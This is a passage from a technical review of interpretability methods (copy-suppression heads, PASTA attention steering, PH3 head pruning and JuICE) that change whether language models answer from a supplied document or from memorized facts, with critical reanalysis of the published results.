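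A head that suppresses only falsehoods should not change the answer to such a prompt. But as the factor rose, both models gave the true answer less often. GPT-2 small fell below 90% at a factor of 5 and below 70% at a factor of 10. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at a factor of 10, and when it missed the true answer it mostly wrote "the" or "also". This is good evidence that the heads suppress whatever the model is about to copy, true or false.

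A further test separated the prompts whose subject contains the true answer from the rest. These made up 62.3% of the GPT-2 set. With the attention multiplied by 10, GPT-2 small gave the memory answer on 71% of them but on only 23% of the other prompts, where 45% of the replies were neither the memory answer nor the supplied one. Together with the results by subject, this suggests that much of the reported rise to 50% came from the model copying the company name from the subject, such as "Honda" from "Honda Aviator", once the heads had suppressed the false name.

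Pythia-6.9B depended less on such clues. Only 2,855 of its 10,000 prompts contained the answer, and on the others the edit raised the share of memory-based answers from about 30% to about 40%. This fits the toy sum, since a larger model has more facts to recall when it can't copy, but the gain is modest.

Campregher and colleagues also tested whether the effect depends on which heads are edited. When they edited randomly chosen heads in the same layers of GPT-2 small, the model kept giving the supplied answer at factors up to 10, and larger factors produced poor output. The choice of heads therefore matters, but "memory head" is a doubtful description of what they do. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, head L24H5 supported the supplied answer on questions about locations and the memory answer on questions about languages, so its average over all prompts was close to zero.

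### Turning the factor towards the document

Since L10H7 and L11H10 suppress copying, a factor below 1 should make GPT-2 small follow the prompt more closely. Campregher and colleagues tested a factor of 0 as well as factors above 1. In some of their prompts, the false claim had the same form as the sentence to complete. In others, the claim began "Consider iPhone. It was developed by" or "Many people know iPhone. It was developed by". The table shows how often GPT-2 small gave the memory answer in 10,000 prompts.

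| Wording of the claim | Wording of the sentence to complete | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 0.7% | 4.1% | 50.3% | 52.7% |
| "Consider" | Plain | 5.1% | 21.9% | 76.5% | 54.3% |
| "Many people know" | Plain | 4.5% | 19.3% | 69.9% | 38.2% |
| "Many people know" | "Many people know" | 0.02% | 0.1% | 29.9% | 33.0% |

When the two sentences have the same form, the model copies almost every time, so there is little left to gain. The second and third rows are more informative because document text rarely matches the wording of a question. In these rows, a factor of 0 cut memory answers by about three quarters. The counts cover only memory answers, so some of the lost ones may have been replaced by a third word instead of the supplied answer. The prompts are also still substitution conflicts of two or three short sentences, tested in a small model from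 2019.

The other way to favour the document is to raise attention to it. If this is done in every head, though, the suppressing heads also attend more to the supplied answer and suppress it more. It's therefore sensible to choose the heads, as PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach) does. *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced this method. The user marks part of the prompt, and the software multiplies the attention to all unmarked tokens by 0.01 in selected heads, then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1 again. If a head had given the marked words 0.2 of its attention, they now get 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01), or about 0.96.

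To select the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each one separately on 1,000 training examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked high on every task. This method requires no assumption about which heads carry memory, and it tests how the attention edit affects the answer, which logit attribution does not. They report that steering 50 to 100 heads gave the best results on LLaMA-7B.

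In their version of the CounterFact test, the prompt states both facts ("Previously …, but currently …") and the user marks the new one. LLaMA-7B gave the new fact a higher probability than the old one on 58.5% of prompts without steering and 99.6% with it. The figure was still 98.8% when they selected the heads without using CounterFact. Steering also worked on reworded questions, where adding worked examples to the prompt had not helped. These are large gains, but the score only compares the two probabilities, and the prompt states which fact is current. This makes the task easier than one where a document contradicts the model's memory without saying so.

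On a formatting task, steering all heads of LLaMA-7B did worse than no steering. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of other information that the heads need, and copy suppression may add to the problem. Lowering attention everywhere also seems unreliable. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reduced attention to a claim across all heads, in prompts that ask whether the user holds a belief they have just stated. This did not consistently help in eight models tested beyond the first two, up to Llama 3.3 70B.

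There is some evidence that pushing a model towards its input is easier than pushing it towards its memory. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) adds a vector to the model's activations instead of editing attention. A small push made the models copy, wherever in the prompt the researchers applied it, and barely raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. Making the models recall a fact took a much stronger push and raised perplexity sharply.

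In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025), Ortu, Jin and colleagues scaled attention in models that read images as well as text. A typical image shows a wolf howling at the sun, and the prompt reads "The wolf is howling at the". They took the 20 heads that most favoured the memory answer ("moon") and the 20 that most favoured the image ("sun"). One edit raised the memory heads' attention to the text and lowered the image heads' attention to the picture, and a second edit did the reverse. LLaVA-NeXT-7B preferred the memory answer on 27% of the examples before editing, 74% after the first edit and 16% after the second. The same edits to 100 random heads made no substantial difference.

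The heads in these models also divided their attention differently from those in GPT-2 small. The image heads gave 61% of their attention to the picture, and the memory heads gave it 29%, so an operator could strengthen one group without also strengthening the other. They would have to check each model to see whether its heads divide this way or all attend to the supplied answer.

The edits to L10H7 and L11H10 are hard to apply to a retrieved document because they act on the one token that holds the supplied answer. A researcher who built the prompt knows where that token is, but an operator with a page of search results usually doesn't, and can at best mark the whole page, as PASTA allows. PASTA also requires a search through all the heads of each new model. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with SpotLight and InstABoost,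 which skip the search and boost attention to the marked text in every head. SpotLight boosts it up to a target share, and InstABoost by a fixed amount. Editing attention after the model has computed it also conflicts with fast attention code, which never stores the full table of attention weights. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) avoids this by steering before the model computes the attention scores.

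## Pruning heads found by path patching, 2024

Jin and colleagues remove whole heads instead of editing the attention to the supplied answer, so they don't have to find that answer in the document first. They call the method PH3, short for "Pruning Head via PatH PatcHing". They released the study in February 2024 and published it that August. It covers eight models. The oldest is GPT-2 XL, from 2019, and the largest is LLaMA2-13B, with 13 billion parameters.

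On prompts about capitals, PH3 raised the context usage rate from 50.3% to 88.8%, averaged over the eight models, while a one-sentence instruction averaged about 85%. Pruning is therefore only slightly better than the easiest alternative if the operator has to choose between them. It adds more when the false claim fills a whole document, or when the operator combines it with the instruction.

### How PH3 scores a head

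Path patching gives each head a context score and a memory score. The context score uses prompts on which the model answered "Rome". Run 1 uses the original prompt. Run 2 uses a corrupted version in which a placeholder token for an unknown word replaces "Rome". Run 3 repeats the original prompt with the other heads frozen, while the head under test takes its output from run 2.

The score compares how far "Rome" leads "Paris" in the first and third runs, averaged over the prompts:

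context score = [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in run 1 − [P(Rome) − P(Paris)] in run 3

Suppose the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.55 and "Paris" 0.35 in run 1, so "Rome" leads by 0.20. If patching head A cuts the lead to 0.03, head A scores 0.17, because the lead shrinks without the information the head normally takes from the word "Rome". If patching head B widens the lead to 0.32, head B scores −0.12, so it normally reduces the lead. PH3 prunes heads like B to make the model follow the document.

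In GPT-2 XL, the context scores lie between about −0.06 and 0.06, so no single head determines the answer when the other heads are frozen.

The memory score is calculated the same way, with the two answers exchanged in the formula. It uses prompts that the model had answered with "Paris". The corrupted prompt keeps "Rome" but replaces "France" with the placeholder in both the false sentence and the question. A head with a positive memory score pushes the model toward "Paris" when the prompt names the country.

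### Which heads the scores can find

The context score is computed by changing only the word "Rome", so it mostly misses heads that recall capitals. A head that reads "France" and promotes "Paris" behaves about the same in both prompts, so patching it has little effect and its score stays near zero. The most negative scores go to heads that respond to "Rome" by making the model less likely to output it, as copy-suppressing heads would. So when PH3 prunes heads to favour the document, it may be removing mainly heads that suppress copying and few that store facts, though the study did not test this. The score also separates the two kinds of head imperfectly, because a head may shift its attention to "France" when "Rome" is replaced.

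The memory score has the opposite weakness. A head that copies any city in the prompt scores near zero, because its output is much the same whichever country is named. A head that finds the question's country in the false sentence and copies the city next to it would get a negative score, and PH3 would prune it to favour "Paris".

The placeholder is also a questionable choice. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends replacing a word with a similar one, such as another city, so that the altered prompt still looks like ordinary text. Putting an unknown-word token in place of a capital makes the prompt look unusual, and a head could get a score just for reacting to that.

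The same paper recommends measuring the difference between two logits, partly because this can detect components that work against an answer, which are the ones PH3 prunes. Jin and colleagues say they measure a change in logits, but their formula uses the symbol for probability. If they used probabilities, prompts on which the model was already almost certain would count for little in the average.

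They checked the labels "memory head" and "context head" on heads ranked by gradient. They took the top 5% for each answer, which is 60 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, and another 5% at random, then found the vocabulary word that each head's output favoured most. Memory heads favoured the memory answer much more often than the other groups did, and context heads favoured the context answer. Even in the best layers, however, heads favoured the matching answer well under half the time. Many heads with either label therefore help an answer even though their output favours a different word.

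### From scores to pruned heads

PH3 prunes the k% of heads with the lowest context scores to make the model favour the document, or the k% with the lowest memory scores to make it favour its memory. The pruning applies to every token in the prompt, so the pruned heads also stop contributing to how the model reads the document.

Jin and colleagues chose k from 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 15, using a development set of 200 samples. In GPT-2 XL, these values correspond to 12, 36, 60, 84, 108 and 180 heads. They report that k = 5 usually worked very well for knowledge conflicts. Once k is chosen, PH3 needs no extra computation when the model answers a question, unlike CAD.

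Path patching scores each head by changing it alone while all the others stay frozen, but pruning sets 60 heads to zero at once and lets every later head respond to the change. Backup heads can then restore part of what the pruning removed. The zeros can also give later heads inputs unlike any they normally receive, as *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* points out. The scores therefore can't predict how well pruning a set of 60 heads will work, so this has to be measured on the development set.

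### PH3 against a plain instruction

The main test, World Capital, consists of one-sentence conflicts like the France example. Jin and colleagues count three kinds of reply (the memory answer, the context answer and anything else) and divide by the total, so a method loses points when it makes the model give some other answer. Before treatment, at most about 1% of replies in any test fell outside the two answers.

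The study compares PH3 with CAD, with a method that prunes heads as PH3 does but ranks them by gradient, and with the prompt instruction "Please answer the question based on the given context, ignoring your internal memory." The table gives the average context usage rate over the eight models, calculated from the study's results for each model.

| Test | Untreated | Instruction | CAD | Pruning by gradient | PH3 | PH3 with instruction |
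|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals, one sentence | 50% | 85% | 78% | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Capitals, document | 40% | 54% | 60% | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| Official languages | 73% | 85% | 89% | 72% | 87% | 94% |
| Countries of cities | 62% | 82% | 89% | 74% | 88% | 96% |
| Continents | 72% | 86% | 86% | 70% | 79% | 93% |

On the one-sentence capitals, PH3 beat the instruction by an average of only 3.5 points, and results differed widely between models. In GPT-J, PH3 reached 99.3% and the instruction 64.5%, but in Pythia-12B, PH3 reached 76.1% and the instruction 93.6%. The instruction also did better in GPT-2 XL and in LLaMA2-13B, where it reached 100%. Over all five tests and eight models, PH3 beat the instruction in 23 of 40 comparisons. Jin and colleagues write that PH3 "significantly outperforms other baselines", which is too strong a claim for PH3 on its own.

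The case for combining PH3 with an instruction is stronger. With both, every model answered from the context at least 95% of the time on the one-sentence capitals. An operator who already uses an instruction would have gained 13 points from pruning on that test and 26 points on documents.

The instruction is also an odd baseline for these models. When Jin and colleagues instead told them to answer from internal memory and ignore the context, the share of context answers still rose, from 50% to 77% on average, and LLaMA2-13B gave the context answer on 99.6% of these prompts. Most of the 35-point gain from the normal instruction therefore seems to have little to do with its meaning. The likely reason is that these are base models, which learned to continue text and were not trained to follow instructions. Instruction-tuned models might respond quite differently, but the study includes none.

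Choosing heads by path patching worked clearly better than choosing them by gradient. Pruning by gradient raised the average rate on the one-sentence capitals by only 5 points, and it lowered the rate in two models, from 40.3% to 19.6% in Pythia-12B and from 39.4% to 33.9% in LLaMA2-13B. The pruning step was the same, so the gap must come from how the heads were ranked. This is consistent with Zhang and Wang's later finding that gradient estimates have large errors on factual prompts.

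### The direction of memory

PH3 made models keep their memorized answers more often than earlier edits did. On the one-sentence capitals questions, it raised the average rate of memorized answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, while instructing the models to use memory cut the rate to 21%. Yu and colleagues had gained only 7 points by scaling up one memory head. Removing several dozen heads that work against the memorized answer is evidently more effective than amplifying one that supports it, at least on questions about capitals.

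The gain was just as large on official languages, where memory answers rose from 27% to 71%. It was smaller on the countries of cities (37% to 55%) and on continents (28% to 55%). In LLaMA2-13B, pruning cut context answers on continents from 93.3% to 45.4% but raised memory answers only from 5.6% to 11.9%. The pruned model gave neither answer on about 43% of the prompts.

### Transfer to other relations

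Jin and colleagues calculated all scores on the one-sentence capitals test and used the heads selected from those scores, unchanged, in the other tests. They built three of these tests from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The prompts state a false official language for a country or city, a false country for a city, or a false continent for a country, then ask for the true one.

Context usage rose in 38 of the 40 combinations of model and test, so the heads are not specific to capitals. Jin and colleagues' conclusion that PH3 finds universal memory and context heads is broader than the data support, because all four relations are about places. Li and colleagues later found that heads from the capitals prompts helped with official languages but not with company headquarters, which suggests that the heads PH3 finds transfer mainly to closely related questions.

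On the three new relations, CAD did better on average than PH3 alone, by 2 or 3 points on languages and countries and by 7 on continents. CAD needs no head search, so it has no selected heads to transfer. On capitals, PH3 beat CAD by 11 points with one sentence and 9 with documents, possibly in part because PH3's heads were selected on capitals.

Another claim in the study is "cross-model generalization", which means that the whole procedure works when repeated on a new model. A head in GPT-J has no counterpart at the same position in LLaMA2-7B, so the heads do not carry over and each model needs its own scores and its own k.

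### Transfer to documents

For the document test, Jin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite each false sentence about a capital as a longer text. These prompts are close to coherent conflicts, and the untreated models answered from the context less often, 40% of the time instead of 50%. PH3 raised the average to 69%, more than either the instruction or CAD did. LLaMA2-7B followed 4.0% of the documents before pruning, 73.4% after pruning, and 85.3% with pruning and the instruction together.

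Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that the heads do more than encode the answer's position in a short sentence. The result supports that much, because heads chosen on a fixed template still helped in most models on documents, where the false capital can appear anywhere.

Pruning failed in both Pythia models. The share of replies giving the context answer rose only from 25.2% to 30.0% in Pythia-6.9B and fell slightly in Pythia-12B, from 35.4% to 33.3%. In Pythia-12B, pruning also had little effect on the memory answer, which fell only from 64.6% to 56.9%. In Pythia-6.9B, it cut the memory answer from 74.8% to 34.4%, but 35.6% of replies then named neither city.

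### Answers that were neither

The largest loss came in the continent test. OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, gave the context answer on 80.8% of these prompts before pruning and 44.1% afterwards. The share of memory answers also fell, from 19.2% to 1.6%. Every reply had been one of these two answers before pruning, but 54.3% were something else afterwards. The effect was milder in GPT-J, where 27% of replies on the same test were neither answer.

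After pruning, OPT-1.3B and Pythia-6.9B lost most of their memorized answers, as intended, but their new answers were often not in the document. A drop in memorized answers can therefore look like success when the model has only become worse at answering. One explanation for the wrong answers is that the pruned heads also had other functions these prompts need, such as linking the question to the right part of the text.

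The pruned OPT-1.3B still seems able to copy the continent, since it gave the context answer on 92.1% of the prompts when Jin and colleagues added the instruction. The pruning may instead have changed what kind of text the model produces after "A:". But the instruction alone had reached 93.3%, so pruning gained nothing on this test even when the instruction repaired the damage. In Pythia-6.9B, the instruction repaired only part of the damage. With it, the pruned model followed 60.4% of the documents, against 44.8% for the instruction without pruning, and still gave a third answer on 15% of them.

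The results do not show what the third answers were. Some could be harmless, such as a reply that starts with a filler word or writes the place name differently. A wrong city would be worse than the memorized one, because it would match neither the document nor the facts.

CAD and the instruction also produced third answers. On the one-sentence capitals, the kind of question used to find PH3's heads, CAD produced them on 13% of the prompts on average, PH3 on 3% and the instruction on less than 2%. On documents, the rates were 21% for CAD, 12% for PH3 and 7% for the instruction. CAD did worst in Pythia-6.9B, where half of all replies to documents fell outside the two answers. But on continents, the kind of question most distant from capitals, PH3 produced third answers on 12% of the prompts and CAD on 6%.

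A few entries in the tables are probably misprints. The two rates for the instruction in Pythia-6.9B add up to 107% on continents. For OPT-2.7B, the row that should show more memory answers on documents has 2.8% memory answers and 87.6% context answers. These are still marked as the best result, so the columns may be swapped. Neither problem affects the averages for the one-sentence capitals.

### Natural Questions

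Jin and colleagues also tested PH3 on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. Each prompt contained the five passages that a search system ranked highest, and the researchers made sure that at least one was relevant. They measured recall, meaning whether the reply contained the correct answer. They did not plant any contradictions, so the test measures whether the pruned models answer better from search results, not whether they resolve conflicts.

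| Method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | OPT-2.7B | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 45.6 | 54.8 | 51.4 | |
| Instruction | 47.6 | 57.4 | 54.1 | 2.4 |
| CAD | 44.5 | 55.0 | 50.2 | −0.7 |
| PH3, k = 1 | 47.1 | 57.5 | 53.5 | 2.1 |
| PH3, k = 3 | 52.2 | 58.6 | 55.4 | 4.8 |
| PH3, k = 5 | 49.4 | 56.3 | 54.0 | 2.6 |
| PH3, k = 3, with instruction | 54.0 | 59.6 | 56.7 | 6.2 |

The study's headline result is an average improvement of 6.2 points for PH3, but that figure matches PH3 combined with the instruction. PH3 alone gained 4.8 points at its best setting. The instruction alone, a single sentence that an operator could type, gained 2.4 points, so pruning added 3.7.

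Recall peaked at k = 3 in all three models and fell at k = 5, the value that usually worked best on conflicts. In GPT-2 XL, raising k from 3 to 5 removes another 24 heads and lowers recall by 2.8 points, to 3.8 points above the untreated score. With 1,000 questions, chance can move a score near 50 by a point or two, so the smaller gaps in the table are uncertain. But recall drops in every model, which suggests that some of the extra heads help with ordinary questions. An operator who tuned k on invented conflicts would probably prune too many heads for real search results.

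The gain in GPT-2 XL is still notable because the heads were found using a single sentence pattern about capitals, while the questions cover many subjects. However, recall doesn't penalize extra words, so a model can score higher without being more accurate if it writes longer replies or copies more from the passages. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) re-tested PH3 more broadly in *CUB* and found near-perfect scores on invented one-sentence conflicts but no comparable gains on realistic questions.

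### Limits that the study states

Jin and colleagues say they kept their task simple so that they could control what varied between prompts. They leave two more realistic situations for later work, in which the document contains irrelevant information or the model can answer only by combining the document with its memory. Irrelevant text matters in practice because search systems often return passages that don't answer the question, and a model that always prefers the prompt would then do worse.

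They also acknowledge that the pruned heads may do more than carry one of the two answers, for instance by helping the model connect distant parts of a text. Pruning may therefore affect the model's original abilities, an effect that they write "remains unexplored". They report no tests of fluency, general knowledge or prompts without a document, and they propose looking for subtler interventions than removing a head.

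## Running the model twice to offset heads with mixed roles, 2025

Pruning a head helps only if the head steers the model away from the document on new prompts, as it did on the prompts used to find it. Li and colleagues, from the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Visa Research, tested this on Gemma-2b, a small Google model. Of the four heads with the largest effect in one-sentence conflicts, two had the opposite effect when a whole paragraph supported the false answer. Removing ten heads together also helped less than removing three, although removing each of the ten alone had helped.

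To offset heads with mixed roles, Just Run Twice (JuICE) runs the model on the same prompt twice. It stores the outputs of a few chosen heads during the first run and adds scaled copies of them during the second. On five tests of whether a model follows its prompt, JuICE raised Gemma's average accuracy from 45.0% to 66.2%, and two Llama models gained more. But only one of the five tests uses documents, and on that test contrastive decoding did better than JuICE on average across the study's six models.

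### One fact in three kinds of prompt

Li and colleagues wrote prompts about six kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. PH3's conflict tests had covered only places. Each fact appears in three prompts. The clean prompt is an unfinished sentence, such as "Lebron James plays the sport of". The substitution conflict adds a false sentence before it, naming tennis as his sport. The coherent conflict opens with four sentences about his supposed tennis career, then asks which sport he plays and begins the answer.

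A coherent conflicting paragraph overrides the model's memory almost completely. On questions about capitals, LLaMA2-7B gave the true answer on 95.1% of clean prompts, 22.3% of substitution conflicts and no coherent conflicts. Jin and colleagues had found nearly the reverse in the same model, which kept its memory answer on 95.5% of their documents about capitals. Jin and colleagues' prompts end with "A:", while the coherent prompts end with "The capital city of France is", which repeats the start of the paragraph word for word. That repetition probably encourages copying, so results on coherent conflicts may not apply to documents in general.

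The first experiment zeroed the attention, the MLP or both in one layer of Gemma at a time, and measured the probability of the true capital. Nearly every removal lowered this probability on clean prompts and raised it on coherent conflicts. On substitution conflicts, some removals raised it and others lowered it. Removing the attention raised the probability for all three kinds of prompt in six of the 26 layers. Removing the MLP did so in one layer, and removing both did so in none.

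Part of this pattern comes from the starting probabilities. Li and colleagues kept only facts that Gemma recalls correctly on clean prompts, so the true capital starts with a high probability there and has little room to rise. In coherent conflicts it starts near zero and can hardly fall. The results for single heads are more informative because they cover both answers.

### Two of four heads reverse their effect

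Li and colleagues removed one head at a time and ranked the heads by how much each removal raised the probability of the context answer in substitution conflicts. The table gives the average change for the top four heads, where 8.0 means head 0 in layer 8.

| Head removed | Context answer: substitution | Context answer: coherent | Memory answer: substitution | Memory answer: coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
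| 8.0 | +0.18 | +0.04 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 15.6 | +0.16 | +0.08 | −0.04 | −0.04 |
| 9.3 | +0.13 | −0.17 | −0.08 | +0.09 |
| 13.5 | +0.11 | −0.13 | −0.03 | +0.07 |

Removing head 8.0 or 15.6 moves Gemma towards the prompt whether a sentence or a paragraph gives the false capital. Removing 9.3 or 13.5 moves it towards the prompt with the sentence but towards its memory with the paragraph. An operator who pruned 9.3 because of the one-sentence results would therefore make Gemma follow longer texts less closely.

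The preprint calls all four "context heads". Li and colleagues changed this to "memory heads" in the published version, which fits better because removing them helps the context answer. Neither label describes head 8.0 well. Removing it raised the probability of the false capital by 0.18 and lowered that of the true one by only 0.03, so the other 0.15 came from words that were neither. On these prompts, the head seems mostly to have kept Gemma from naming either city.

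The evidence covers only four heads, one model and one kind of fact. The two kinds of conflict also differ in format, since only the coherent prompt contains a question. Dotsinski and colleagues found that rewording a prompt as a question had a large effect on GPT-2 small, so the format may explain some of the reversal.

### Why ten removals can do less than three

For the second observation, Li and colleagues used a small part of the capitals data to find heads whose removal raised the memory answer in coherent conflicts. They then removed the best one, three or ten of these heads at once and tested Gemma on the remaining prompts.

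| Heads removed | Probability of the true capital |
|---|---|
| None | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 0.14 |

The probability fell by 0.10 as the number of removed heads increased from three to ten. If each removal made a fixed contribution to the logits, it could only have risen. Li and colleagues say this is probably because each head's behavior depends on the output of earlier layers. Removing a head in layer 8 changes the input to a head in layer 15, which may then no longer promote the same answer as before. Removing the layer 15 head as well can then do harm.

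Li and colleagues call this the "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory", where parametric memory means the facts stored in the weights. The term covers two claims. The first is that a head's role depends on its input, which the experiments on Gemma support directly. The second, stated in the abstract, is that influential heads contribute to both answers at the same time. The Gemma results are consistent with the second claim but don't establish it, because they measure how removing heads changes the final answer, not what each head writes. A head could write the same content in both kinds of prompt while later layers use it differently.

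### How JuICE chooses heads

JuICE deals with the first problem, heads that change roles, through its selection rule:

1. Take four example facts. When the aim is to strengthen memory, each one appears as a clean prompt, a substitution conflict and a coherent conflict, which makes 12 prompts.
2. For each head, add a multiple of the head's own output to that output and record how much the probability of the desired answer changes. Do this with several positive and several negative multiples, and keep separate totals for each kind of prompt.
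3. Discard any head whose total is negative on any kind of prompt.
4. Sum the totals of the remaining heads over the kinds of prompt. Keep the K best heads for positive multiples and the K best for negative ones.

If the goal is to favor the context answer, removing head 9.3 or 13.5 from the table would fail step 3, because each has a gain in one kind of conflict and a loss in the other. Heads 8.0 and 15.6 would pass.

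Li and colleagues set K to 5 for the smaller models (Gemma, Phi-2 and StableLM 2) and to 10 for the larger ones (LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA3-8B and OLMo-7B). With K heads in each of two lists, the method changes up to 10 heads in the smaller models and up to 20 in the larger ones. The search happens only once per model and direction, but it takes many runs. LLaMA2-7B has 1,024 heads, so 12 prompts require 12,288 runs for every multiple tried.

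The figure of four examples also leaves out the validation set that Li and colleagues use to choose the strength of the edit after the search. They do not give the size of this set. They try 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the heads with positive multiples and 0, −1, −2 and −3 for the others, which makes 24 combinations. They do not say whether they used one combination for all the datasets or tuned it for each.

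In a separate test on Gemma, varying the number of selection examples from one to ten made little difference to performance. A single example was enough to find useful heads.

### Two runs instead of one

The second run is meant to solve the other problem, that edits interfere with each other. In the first run, the software changes nothing and stores the output of each selected head. In the second, it adds a multiple β of the stored output to whatever the head produces this time:

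new output = second-run output + β × first-run output

Li and colleagues also tested a single-run version, Just Run Once (JuNE), which uses the same heads but adds β times each head's output to that output. This scales the head by α = 1 + β, so β = −1 prunes it and β = −3 reverses its output at twice the normal strength.

JuNE and JuICE treat the earliest selected head the same way because its input hasn't changed, but they differ from the next selected head onwards. Suppose a head in layer 15 copies "Rome" in the first run, but supports "Paris" once the software has cancelled a head in layer 8. With β = −1, JuNE deletes the new support for "Paris", while JuICE keeps it and subtracts the "Rome" output stored from the first run.

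This method requires two runs of the model for every token it writes, about the same as CAD and twice the computation of PH3. Li and colleagues write that the stored outputs may slightly slow the model and use more memory, which understates the slowdown if the runs happen one after the other. The software could in principle run them in parallel, since each edit needs only the first-run output from the same layer, but that would save time, not computation.

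### A small model in which one head does both jobs

To explain why a head would carry both answers, Li and colleagues analyze a two-layer transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs, which has two tasks. In factual recall, the prompt contains a subject such as "France" among unrelated words and ends with a fixed query word, and the model must output the stored answer, "Paris". In the copying task, called induction, the query word appears earlier in the prompt followed by some other word, and the model must repeat that other word when the query word appears again at the end.

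One set of weights solves both the copying task and the recall task. The first head attends from each token to the one before it, marking each word with its predecessor. The second head, at the end of the prompt, attends to the word marked as following the query word, with strength C₁, and to any known subject, with strength C₂. It writes the copied word with strength C₃ and the stored answer with strength C₄. Li and colleagues prove that gradient descent, the usual training procedure, can produce the second head starting from zero weights. The proof assumes that the first head works perfectly, that attention is linear, and that the stored vectors are at right angles to one another.

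A knowledge conflict arises when one prompt contains both a subject and an earlier query word. In a prompt of T tokens, the second head gives the two answers these logits:

copied word: C₃ · e^C₁ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂ + T − 2)

stored answer: C₄ · e^C₂ / (e^C₁ + e^C₂ + T − 2)

The model therefore gives the memory answer when e^C₂ · C₄ is larger than e^C₁ · C₃. Li and colleagues note that these strengths depend on how many training examples the model saw for each task. This would fit Yu and colleagues' finding that models are more likely to give the memory answer for frequent facts.

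Now suppose the operator wants the memory answer. As an example, take T = 10, C₁ = 3, C₂ = 1 and C₃ = C₄ = 10. The model starts out strongly in favor of copying:

| Edit | Logit of copied word | Logit of stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 0.9 |
| Both heads deleted in one run | 0 | 0 |
| Stored outputs of both heads subtracted in the second run | −5.7 | 1.4 |
| Only the first head deleted, in one run | 0.9 | 2.3 |

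Deleting both heads fails because only the second head supplies either answer, so without it the model can only guess from its whole vocabulary. JuICE cancels the first head, which removes the mark the second head uses to find what to copy. In the second run, the second head therefore attends mainly to the subject and gives the stored answer a logit of 2.3. Subtracting its first-run output, which was mostly copying, leaves the stored answer ahead.

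The last row, which is not part of the proof, shows a weakness in the argument. Deleting only the first head gives the memory answer in a single run, by a logit margin of about 1.5. JuICE's advantage in this example depends on the operator having chosen both heads. The proof assumes that PH3 would choose both, but the first head here influences the answer only through the second, and path patching gives such a head a score near zero. The theory shows how training could produce one head with two roles, but not that heads such as 9.3 in Gemma work this way.

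### Results when the prompt should win

Li and colleagues used two existing benchmarks for the direction that matters most to document-based systems. NQ-Swap takes questions and passages from Natural Questions and replaces the answer in the passage with another name. MemoTrap has four tasks in which an instruction conflicts with a familiar phrase. One prompt asks for a quote that ends in "early" and supplies the opening "Better late than", so a model that follows the instruction must finish with "early" instead of "never".

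The table shows accuracy averaged over NQ-Swap and the four MemoTrap tasks. The instruction was for the models to rely on the supplied text and ignore their memory. PH3 is the version with 200 examples.

| Model | Untreated | Instruction | CAD | PH3 | JuNE | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2b | 45.0 | 47.4 | 51.1 | 60.0 | 52.4 | 66.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 34.9 | 39.5 | 39.6 | 51.9 | 48.6 | 66.6 |
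| LLaMA3-8B | 43.4 | 46.9 | 51.2 | 55.6 | 53.4 | 66.8 |
| OLMo-7B | 38.2 | 35.5 | 41.4 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 56.5 |
| Phi-2 | 48.3 | 46.2 | 51.9 | 49.7 | 51.3 | 52.2 |
| StableLM 2 | 40.2 | 41.1 | 45.9 | 48.4 | 41.6 | 49.9 |

Li and colleagues report a CAD average of 41.4 for LLaMA2-7B, but their five separate results average 39.6. For OLMo-7B, the CAD and instruction results are identical on all four MemoTrap tasks, which is probably a copying error.

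JuICE has the highest average in every model. Its margin over the next best method is 6 to 15 points in Gemma and the two Llama models, the three models in the paper's main text. In the other three, which appear only in an appendix, the margin is below 2 points. The benefit of the second run also varies by model. JuICE beats JuNE by 13 to 18 points in Gemma and the Llama models, but by 1.9 points in OLMo-7B and 0.9 in Phi-2.

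The averages partly reflect how Li and colleagues chose the heads. They selected them on Proverb Ending, one of the four MemoTrap tasks, and JuICE gains most on that task. Accuracy on it rose from 26.5% to 74.6% in Gemma, from 26.6% to 77.1% in LLaMA2-7B and from 24.5% to 75.4% in LLaMA3-8B. Without Proverb Ending, the average gain falls from 21 to 15 points in Gemma, from 32 to 27 in LLaMA2-7B and from 23 to 16 in LLaMA3-8B. JuICE still leads PH3 in all three models, by 3.5 points in Gemma, 16 in LLaMA2-7B and 7 in LLaMA3-8B. PH3 also used heads chosen on Proverb Ending, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

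The selection rule may also have had less information about the proverbs. Li and colleagues describe clean, substitution and coherent versions only for the six kinds of fact. If each proverb had a single version, step 3 could not check whether a head helped consistently across kinds of conflict.

### NQ-Swap, the one test with documents

| Model | Untreated | Instruction | CAD | PH3 | JuICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
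| Gemma-2b | 38.7 | 40.9 | 56.9 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 24.5 | 39.6 | 29.8 | 48.2 | 49.5 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 18.5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 25.3 | 35.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 17.1 | 11.2 | 41.0 | 29.4 | 27.4 |
| Phi-2 | 24.8 | 22.7 | 41.1 | 24.6 | 30.1 |
| StableLM 2 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 37.0 | 11.5 | 13.0 |
| Average | 22.3 | 26.5 | 40.1 | 31.7 | 35.6 |

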